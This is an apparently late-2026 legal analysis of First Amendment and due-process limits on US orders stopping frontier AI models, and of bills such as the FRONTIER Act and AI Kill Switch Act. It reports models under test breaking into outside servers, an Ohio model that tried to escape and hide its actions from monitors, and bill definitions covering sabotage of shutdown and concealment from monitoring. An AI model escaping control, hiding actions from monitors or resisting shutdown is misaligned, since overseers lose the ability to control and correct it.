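A stop order that violated the First Amendment would not survive in court even if Congress had clearly authorized it. American courts rarely allow prior restraints, which are government orders that forbid expression before it takes place. Whether a stop order is a prior restraint depends largely on whether it stops expression, and Mark and Scher give different answers for different parts of an AI system.

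They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that developers use to train and run models, because engineers write them as text and discuss them with one another. Their main support comes from court cases about the export controls on encryption in the 1990s. The State Department required Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, to get a licence before publishing Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. A federal district court held in 1996 that source code is speech. A panel of the Ninth Circuit agreed in 1999 that the licensing rules were a prior restraint, but its opinion is not binding because the court withdrew it to rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing took place. In a similar case in 2000, *Junger v. Daley*, the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but added that courts should consider what the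 code does when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it.

Model weights probably get less protection, because people don't read billions of numbers to learn what their author thinks. Mark and Scher compare weights with object code, the version of a program that a machine runs, and the Ninth Circuit panel did not extend its ruling to object code.

A model's answers are much closer to ordinary speech. A person who uses a chatbot to write an essay is expressing something with a tool, even if the result is not quite what they intended. Readers have rights too, since the Supreme Court has protected Americans' right to receive even foreign propaganda. Mark and Scher doubt that courts will treat the model itself as a speaker. Corporations have speech rights because they are made up of people, which a model is not.

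Critics of government approval think this division leaves too little protected. According to an article reproduced by Encode, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that rules to make a model "safe" might avoid free-speech problems up to a point but could eventually run into them. Others might argue that a language model's only function is to produce expression, so its workings cannot be separated from what it expresses. Safety training can also shift a model's political slant, so a compulsory safety test could change its answers on subjects the regulator never meant to touch. A critic could also argue that if the First Amendment protects a newspaper, it should prevent the government from banning the printing press.

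This objection is strong against an order that closes a public chatbot but weaker against a restriction on weights, because courts have often upheld limits on code that does something dangerous or unlawful, even when they accepted that the code was partly expressive. In 2001 the Second Circuit upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. In 2008 a federal court in Arizona let a prosecution proceed over the export of software that simulated a nuclear plant. Defense Distributed also argued that its gun files were speech, and it failed to get a preliminary injunction in either court that considered the request.

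If a licensing system does restrict speech, Mark and Scher think it can survive with safeguards from Supreme Court cases on film censorship and other permits. The licensing authority must have clear standards and decide promptly, the applicant must be able to go to court, and the government must justify a refusal. A system that applies regardless of the content of speech may not need all these safeguards. But a test of whether a model will explain how to make a pathogen depends on content, so a court might apply strict scrutiny, which requires a restriction to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest.

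Mark and Scher see some support for regulators in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The Supreme Court upheld a law that barred an American charity from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to two designated terrorist groups, even though there was no proof that either group was about to attack the United States. A court could likewise accept the risk of future harm from a model without proof that the harm is imminent. Mark and Scher expect this argument to work better for biological weapons than for loss of control, which some judges may find too abstract.

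Orders to keep AI research secret would be the hardest to defend. In 1971 the government tried to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, and lost. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country, and Mark and Scher treat that standard as the test for secrecy orders. The government has met it at least once. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on the design of the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material.

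The Wisconsin judge who issued the order against *The Progressive* knew what a hydrogen bomb could do. In 2025, Mark and Scher saw no comparable evidence of destruction by AI. The government can now cite the intrusions by models under test in the summer of 2026 as concrete evidence, but breaking into a software company is far less serious than the damage that justified that order.

An order to halt a training run would probably raise the fewest First Amendment problems, because it stops a computation and leaves everyone free to publish what they know. The developer could argue that the government was suppressing a work before its author had finished it, but a court that does not regard weights as speech would have little reason to agree. However, officials have the weakest statutory powers at the training stage.

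### Notice, reasons and a chance to reply

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take property without due process, and the Fourteenth applies the same rule to the states. To claim this protection, a company has to show that it has a property interest. Mark and Scher rely on a 1972 case, *Board of Regents v. Roth*, in which a professor on a one-year contract had no right to a hearing when his university did not renew it, because he had only hoped to stay. By that reasoning, a developer probably has no property interest in a model it has not trained, though it could argue that the money it has already spent gives it one. Its claim is much stronger once it has customers under contract.

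If there is a property interest, courts weigh its importance against the government's interest, and consider how likely a mistake is and whether more procedure would prevent one. They usually expect a hearing before the government acts. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first considering whether he was likely to be liable. In an emergency, the hearing can come later. In 1908 the Court let Chicago seize food that inspectors thought was rotten before giving the owner a hearing. Mark and Scher think a court would also let the government act against a dangerous model before a hearing if it had evidence of an impending emergency.

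Even in an emergency, the government may have to explain a stop order afterwards. In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), the D.C. Circuit considered a presidential order that made a Chinese-owned company sell wind farms near a naval site in Oregon. The statute barred courts from reviewing the President's decision, but the judges still heard the company's due process claim. They held that the company should have received the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it.

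Anthropic received verbal evidence and met officials three days after the shutdown, but Lutnick gave no reasons in his letter. A judge might well accept that the department could act on a Friday evening without a hearing, but still find the order unlawful because the department gave no written explanation in the next two weeks. The government would reply that nobody has a right to export, and that Anthropic lost its American sales only because it could not check its users' nationality.

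Agencies often say that proper procedure takes too long, which can be true for general rules. Mark and Scher describe a White House review of up to 90 days, a public comment period of 30 to 60 days and then a second review of up to 90 days. A frontier model might be out of date before the rule took effect. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI regulators from much of this process. BIS needs such an exemption less, because section 4821 already exempts its export rules from the ordinary comment requirement. It could have published a standard for dangerous models on the day it wrote to Anthropic.

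### When a request becomes coercion

Officials can avoid most of these challenges by asking a developer to stop, because a court then has no order to cancel. They may try to persuade a company, but the First Amendment bars them from using threats to suppress speech.

The leading case, *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), concerned a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission had no power to ban books, but in its notices it thanked distributors in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers then visited to ask what action the distributors had taken. The Supreme Court treated this as an unlawful system of informal censorship because the distributors were not really free to refuse.

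The Court applied the same principle in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, alleged that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had pressed insurers to stop doing business with it. It said she had offered in one meeting to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if the insurer helped. The Court unanimously allowed the claim to proceed. Judges in such cases consider how the official worded the request, whether the official had power over the recipient, whether the recipient took the request as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences for refusing.

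The government's request to delay GPT-5.6 meets some of these tests, because the same administration had the power to send OpenAI a letter like the one Anthropic received. But there is no published evidence that anyone threatened to do so. Kessler's July warning to developers that stray from the voluntary framework is closer to a threat, though he gave it after OpenAI had agreed.

A developer would also have to show that releasing a model is expression, so the dispute over weights and answers would arise again. Even if it did show this, it might lose because of the government's purpose. Vullo allegedly wanted to punish a group for its views, whereas officials who fear cyberattacks can say they want to prevent crime and do not care what opinions the model expresses.

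Customers would have even more trouble. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), people sued federal officials whom they blamed for the removal of their social media posts. The Supreme Court rejected the suit because the plaintiffs could not sufficiently connect the officials' pressure to the platforms' decisions. OpenAI's customers could not easily prove that the company would have launched GPT-5.6 on time without the government's request.

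### Weak points in the text of an order

A lawyer can spot many of these problems by reading the order and the provision it cites. One sign of trouble is a missing standard. Rozenshtein called the June letter "standardless", and a court cannot check whether the department applied its test correctly if the letter contains none. If the order also restricts speech, the omission may be enough to invalidate it, because the Supreme Court has repeatedly rejected permit systems that let officials decide as they please. An order would be much easier to defend if it named the dangerous capability, the test that revealed it and the result that would end the restriction.

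An order can also be broader than its stated reason. Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence services in certain countries but restricted all foreigners. Under strict scrutiny, a court would ask whether a narrower order would have worked. Mark and Scher point out that "narrowly tailored" does not mean perfectly tailored, so the government could defend some excess by explaining why Anthropic had no reliable way to keep out only the users who posed a concern. The mismatch would also help a company that had to prove a patent error, since a judge could see it by comparing the order with the rule.

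A company singled out for restrictions could also bring an equal protection claim. The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection can cover one person whom officials treat worse than others for no rational reason. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), the Supreme Court let a homeowner pursue such a claim because her village had demanded a 33-foot strip of her land before connecting her to the water supply, but only 15 feet from her neighbours. Mark and Scher think AI developers will rarely win this way, because a regulator needs only a rational explanation. The government had one in June, since Amazon's researchers had demonstrated a bypass of Fable 5.

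A claim of retaliation might be more dangerous for the government. Rozenshtein wrote that officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities, and that Hegseth publicly celebrated the order against a company he had already tried to exclude from military work. A California judge later found that the earlier designation punished Anthropic for its public criticism. This does not prove that Lutnick had the same motive, but a court would want to know why he wrote to only one developer. The department could have answered that with a short comparison of Fable 5 and rival models, written before the letter went out, but it has not published one.

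## Bills that would create a power to stop frontier models

In his June letter to Anthropic, Lutnick relied on a rule about military intelligence, gave no reasons and set no condition for lifting the restriction. Congress could avoid those weaknesses with a statute written for frontier models. Its drafters would have to decide who can issue an order, what it can stop, what officials must show first, how long it lasts and who reviews it. Members of Congress and one developer made at least six proposals between July and November 2026.

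Two House bills introduced on 23 July 2026 set out in detail a power to stop frontier models. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsored the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925). Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsored the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917).

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) draws on Reuters' reporting to describe a bill that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating. They had published no text by mid-September. Anthropic has privately given members of Congress its own draft bill, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). On 10 November, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, MeriTalk reports. The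 Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, summarised in *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide), would go furthest.

| Proposal | Who decides | What an order or rule could stop | What officials must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Development, internal use, release | An imminent catastrophic risk |
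| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | Running a model and access to it | That a listed incident has occurred |
| Senate draft | Still under negotiation | Release | That a model is unsafe |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request | Release and use | An imminent risk above $1 billion or 50 casualties |
| American AI Security Act | National Security Agency, under Commerce rules | Release | Nothing, because review comes first |
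| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | Development and release | That a model has certain capabilities |

### Who decides

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce must consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but does not need that official's agreement. The Secretary must also prepare a technical assessment before making a full finding of risk, but only if the department has published methods for one, so a Secretary can avoid this duty by not publishing any.

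Lieu and Moran would give the decision to stop a model to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend water systems, hospitals and power grids. CISA would be well placed to see how a runaway model was affecting a hospital, but it does not specialise in testing models. Gottheimer and Lawler would have the National Security Agency (NSA) do the testing. Gottheimer argues that outside testers are useful but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review.

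Officials also need to learn about a dangerous model in time. The FRONTIER Act would require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. An organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. If the developer in the Ohio example met those thresholds, the government would no longer depend on an employee to call.

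Anthropic's draft has the same 72-hour rule for outside evaluators, but the Commerce Department could then halt the model only by asking a federal judge in Washington to order it. A judge has no reason to favour or punish a particular developer, but also has no expertise in AI and would have to choose between the government's experts and the company's. Going to court need not cause a long delay, since federal judges can grant temporary orders within a day when the evidence is ready.

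### Training, internal use and release

The FRONTIER Act expressly lets the Secretary suspend or restrict "development, deployment, or internal use", which no current American statute does. An order can be limited to particular users, purposes or means of access. Unless it provides otherwise, it also covers fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid the order by distilling the banned model into a new one.

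The bill's definitions leave some doubt about whether the power covers the start of a training run. A frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. The 100-day run of 10^27 operations in the European example would pass that threshold at the end of day 10. Until then, the developer could argue that no frontier model existed. It could also argue that nobody had yet used the model in commerce, which the definition requires too. The Secretary could answer that the order concerns the *development* of such a model, and that the bill covers companies that have "initiated the training" of one. The Secretary's reading is better, because the developer's would make the word "development" nearly useless.

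The AI Kill Switch Act lists four actions that an order may include: stopping inference, ending users' access, suspending particular accounts or patterns of use, and shutting the system down. Stopping inference would also halt internal use, because a developer's staff cannot use a model without running it. The list does not mention training, but it is not exhaustive, and an order need only be "proportionate" to the incident, so officials could try to include a pause in training.

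The bill covers only companies that offer a costly system to outsiders and earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. A laboratory that kept all its models to itself would not be covered. If "such technology" means the particular model, a newly released model would not be covered either, because it earned nothing the year before. The Secretary would have to update these definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and could close that gap.

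The reported Senate power and the NSA review both apply to release. Anthropic's draft would let a judge block release or use. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the draft would also bar other agencies from suspending development, which suggests that the judge's power is meant to cover development too.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from Sanders and Casar, would regulate development most directly. It would permanently ban developing or deploying artificial superintelligence and pause other advanced development until a new regulator has rules in place. It defines superintelligence to include systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", systems that someone could easily modify to do so, and systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

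Under this bill, officials would have to judge a system's capability but would not have to forecast harm. That would make the test easier to apply at the training stage, but the definition is loose. Nobody has settled how many tasks make a "broad range", or whose performance counts as human. Because its managers could face up to 20 years in prison, a developer would want to know both before starting a training run.

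### Whether the AI Kill Switch Act requires harm

Accounts of the AI Kill Switch Act differ on what would trigger an order. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes orders against a system that "can cause catastrophic harm", and Law360 describes the bill similarly. *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (Tom's Hardware) reports that a deployed model must actually cause such harm. *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (TechRepublic) is closer to the bill's text, describing an order after a "covered incident".

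The bill allows an order only if the Secretary determines that a covered incident "has occurred". There are four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

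Unintended conduct counts as an incident only if it causes death or damage. Other kinds of incident need not cause either, so the Secretary could act before anyone was hurt, for example after a model hid its actions from a monitor. But an incident must already have occurred, and capability alone is not one. A test showing that a model could help an amateur make a pathogen would not be enough.

The definition also excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Some exclusion makes sense, because developers need to provoke bad behaviour in tests without risking a shutdown. But read broadly, the exclusion would cover the model in Ohio, which tried to escape and hide its actions during internal tests, and might even cover the intrusion at Hugging Face, which began as a test. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), an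 opinion article on Lieu's website, cites that intrusion as a reason to pass the bill.

In the Hugging Face case, the government would have a good argument that the bill's testing exclusion no longer applied. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and a model that has broken into another company's servers is no longer in one. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so the question could still end up in court. Adding a sentence stating that the exclusion ends when a model acts on any system outside the test would settle it.

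### A 1 in 200 chance of a $40 billion attack

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft let the government act on a forecast of harm. Both use a threshold of $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths or serious injuries, but it is unclear how that threshold applies when the harm is uncertain.

Suppose a developer plans to release a model next week. An evaluator estimates a 1 in 200 chance that the release will lead to a cyberattack costing $40 billion, and expects no deaths or injuries. The expected loss is therefore $200 million. Officials want to know whether this meets a trigger of imminent risk above $1 billion or 50 casualties.

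Whether the release meets the trigger depends on whether the statute sets a minimum probability as well as a minimum severity. If it sets only a severity, the release meets the trigger, because the possible attack would cost 40 times the threshold. If it requires an *expected* loss above $1 billion, the release falls well short, because the chance of a $40 billion attack would have to exceed 1 in 40. A rule requiring the attack to be more likely than not would be even harder to meet.

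The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to damage above the threshold, but it does not specify a probability. "Material" must exclude some remote possibilities, or the Secretary could stop almost any capable model. Whether it excludes a 1 in 200 chance is a matter of judgement. European insurance law requires insurers to hold enough capital to survive a loss with roughly that chance of occurring in a year, so careful people take that level of risk seriously. A developer would answer that 199 times out of 200 the government would have blocked a useful product without preventing any damage.

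Another definition in the bill requires verification organisations to weigh the "probability and magnitude" of a model's risks against those of its benefits when they assess a developer's safeguards. The definition of catastrophic risk omits that phrase. A court could infer that the Secretary can issue an emergency order without such weighing, and that a small chance of an enormous loss is enough.

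The bill also defines an imminent catastrophic risk broadly, as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so the risk has to be near, but not necessarily the attack. If a release is a week away, the risk is impending even if criminals would need a year to prepare an attack. Baker Botts describes the trigger in Anthropic's draft as a "foreseeable, near-term risk", which a judge might well read as requiring the attack itself to be close.

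The developer's best argument may be that too little of the $40 billion counts under the FRONTIER Act, which covers only damage to or loss of property and excludes falls in share value. Much of the cost of a cyberattack can be lost business and staff time. If only $800 million of the total were property damage, the attack would fall below the threshold. Lieu and Moran use the broader term "economic damages", which would probably include lost business.

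A threshold based on severity alone can also exclude a model with a higher expected loss than one it covers. A model certain to cause $900 million in property damage would fall below the threshold, while a model with a 1 in 200 chance of causing $40 billion would exceed it, although its expected loss is only $200 million.

On the same facts, the AI Kill Switch Act would not allow an order, since no incident has occurred. Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA could recommend changes without meeting any numerical test. The Senate draft would impose a duty of care, which requires reasonable precautions. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary might be able to demand proof of those precautions. American courts often judge whether a precaution is reasonable by comparing its cost with the probability and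 size of the harm, so the 1 in 200 estimate would be directly relevant to that comparison.

Congress could make the rule clearer by stating a probability, such as a 1 percent chance within a year of damage above $1 billion. The evaluator's 0.5 percent would then fall below the threshold. A sliding scale, in which a larger possible loss needs a lower probability, would treat the $900 million case more sensibly. Either rule would depend on estimates that, unlike an insurer's estimates of house fires, nobody can check against a long record. Two honest evaluators could easily put the same risk at 1 in 200 and 1 in 2,000. A stated probability would still help, because the evaluators and the court would at least be answering the same question.

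### Deadlines and review

The FRONTIER Act has two kinds of order. One is a provisional order, which the Secretary can issue on a preliminary determination of risk, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too imminent for that, the order can take effect before the developer gets either. It lapses after 45 days at most.

The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary must hand over the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The Secretary can pick the hearing officer. A final order requires a written finding of risk, lasts 90 days and can be renewed only on a new finding.

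A court can review the case only after a final order. If the developer requested a hearing on day 10 and the Secretary took the full 30 days, the final order would come around day 40. The June order against Anthropic lasted eighteen days, so under this bill it could have ended before a judge considered whether the evidence justified it. A Secretary who let every provisional order lapse would never have to defend the evidence for one in court.

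The bill makes an exception for claims that its emergency power or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. That exception does not clearly cover a developer who accepts that the statute is valid but claims the Secretary used it to punish criticism. Judges would be reluctant to turn such a claim away, but the government could argue from the text that they must wait to hear it.

The Lieu-Moran bill does almost the opposite. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider, and the request is denied if the Secretary does not answer within five days. The company can also appeal to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, without waiting for a final order. But the order has no expiry date, and the bill does not require anyone to state what would end it.

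A better statute would combine one bill's time limits with the other's early access to court. For example, it could let the Secretary stop a model for seven days, then require a judge's approval to continue. Officials could still act on a Friday evening without waiting for a judge. Under that rule, Lutnick would have had to justify the June order to a judge by 19 June, instead of leaving the restriction in place until 30 June.

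The American AI Security Act would give the NSA 30 days to evaluate a model, with one possible extension of 30 more. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but could release the model anyway if the government missed its deadline. This protects developers from indefinite delays, but it also means that an understaffed agency could allow a dangerous model to be released by default. Each substantial modification would require another review, so a developer that made such changes every month could have several reviews running at once.

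The maximum penalty for disobeying an order is $20 million a day under the AI Kill Switch Act and $10 million per violation per day under the FRONTIER Act. A developer with annual revenue of $36.5 billion takes in $100 million a day and could pay either for some time. The FRONTIER Act also allows up to ten years in prison for wilful violations, which is likely to worry executives more.

### Abuse against disfavoured companies

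Officials with the power to stop a model within hours could use it to ruin the product launch of a company they disliked. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes this fear reasonable. Under the FRONTIER Act, the department that wrote the June letter would decide whether to stop a model.

The sponsors can point to several safeguards. An order must describe the conduct that creates the risk and state what would end the restriction. The Secretary must send it to Congress within three days and publish final orders, with redactions where necessary. These requirements would make it easier to show that an order's stated reason was a pretext, though for the first 45 days the company could make that case only to the public and to the department itself.

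The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to limit a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop an official who tried to do so another way. The words "any action that has the purpose or effect" of limiting a model might even cover informal requests like the one to OpenAI over GPT-5.6.

The restriction is easy to avoid because it depends on the official's reason. In June, Lutnick cited foreign military intelligence, not an imminent catastrophe, and an official could do the same again. The clause also wouldn't prevent an official from using export law against a risk they considered serious but not imminent. Congress could close this gap by barring other agencies from stopping a domestic release for any safety reason, but that would be risky unless the new power covered every danger the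 older powers do.

Anthropic's draft deals with abuse more directly, by requiring officials to persuade a judge before stopping a model. Other developers would get the same protection, as with Anthropic's proposal to California.

### High thresholds and the companies that propose them

The News International notes that $1 billion and 50 casualties are high thresholds, and that Anthropic, which wrote the draft, is one of the companies it would regulate. In September, before Anthropic's draft became public, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, told Senate leaders in a letter that the government, not AI companies, should set binding safety standards.

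Anthropic's spokesperson called the policies "sensible". To defend the threshold, the company can also point to similar figures in California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. The threshold applies to possible losses, so officials would not have to wait for a billion dollars of damage. Baker Botts observes that no disclosed AI incident has caused losses on that scale. The government might still have been able to use the power in the past, because an incident that causes little damage can reveal a much larger danger.

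The objection is stronger against the list of dangers. Anthropic's draft covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and a model escaping its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and conduct without meaningful human oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Anthropic's list would not cover help with a nerve agent, even if hundreds of people might die. Congress could keep the high threshold and add chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons to the list.

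The $100 million threshold in the AI Kill Switch Act is a tenth of Anthropic's, but it is not necessarily easier to meet. Officials would have to show that the loss had already happened, unless they could rely on one of the other three kinds of incident.

### Doubts about shutting down a whole model

The Washington Examiner opinion article *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* describes a scenario in which a rogue AI disables air traffic control and changes the passwords on its own servers, locking out the people trying to stop it. The article argues that such scenarios come from science fiction and make for bad policy.

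An order to stop an AI system helps only if the developer can carry it out, so the AI Kill Switch Act requires companies to maintain the ability to stop their systems as well as to use it when ordered. The bill cannot guarantee that the mechanism will work against a model that interferes with it, although a company that still controls the building where the model runs can also cut the power.

Shutting down an entire model can do harm, because hospitals or utilities may depend on it and defenders may be using it to find the flaws that attackers are exploiting. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when designing the shutdown rules, along with milder steps such as slowing the system, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could likewise limit a restriction to certain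 users or uses.

These narrower measures mostly resolve the objection when criminals are misusing a model through known accounts. They are less useful when the model itself is dangerous, because officials may not know which of its abilities to disable.

### Stronger state laws

The FRONTIER Act would prevent states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as the laws the act is aimed at. The Senate draft and Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws.

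Supporters want one national standard so that a developer does not have to write three versions of the same report. In return, states would get a federal law with an express power to stop a dangerous model, which none of the three state laws contains. State attorneys general could also sign up to receive reports and could sue over violations of the reporting and verification rules.

But a federal power is useful only if the official who holds it is willing to use it. If a Secretary of Commerce refused to act, a state would already have lost its own sources of information about the danger. In its September letter, the coalition asked Congress to set a minimum standard and let states go beyond it.

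The federal bill's list of subjects that states may not regulate does not include court orders against dangerous models, so California might still be able to let its Attorney General ask a judge to suspend one. But Anthropic's October proposal to the state relied on independent evaluators to report the danger, and the bill would forbid California to require those evaluations. Anthropic's federal draft would apparently override some state rules on the same subject. The AI Kill Switch Act has no clause overriding state AI safety laws.

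### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will take control in January. They hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. President Trump can veto a bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Even a united Democratic party would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Most bills also need 60 votes to reach a final vote in the Senate.

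None of the proposals had become law by the end of November. Those already introduced will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

The FRONTIER Act was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties. Trahan has been rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not accepted the changes. Her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also add audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Losing Obernolte would make it harder to find the Republican votes the bill needs.

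Lieu had wanted Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act in 2026 and now plans to push it in the next Congress. Moran, his Republican co-sponsor, will help lead a new AI safety caucus of more than two dozen House members from both parties.

The Senate negotiators will lose some of their influence in January, when Thune will no longer be majority leader and Cruz will no longer chair the Commerce Committee. Klobuchar, the Democrat in the talks, has said any agreement must require developers to work with government experts to test their models. Anthropic's text is still a private draft, which a member of Congress would have to introduce.

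The American AI Security Act was referred to the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees only weeks before the session ended. Gottheimer has said that national security and rogue AI agents are among the subjects he will work on in the new Congress. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is also in committee. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan has based his own proposal on it. Representative Ro Khanna, a co-sponsor of the act, plans a separate bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until safeguards are in place.
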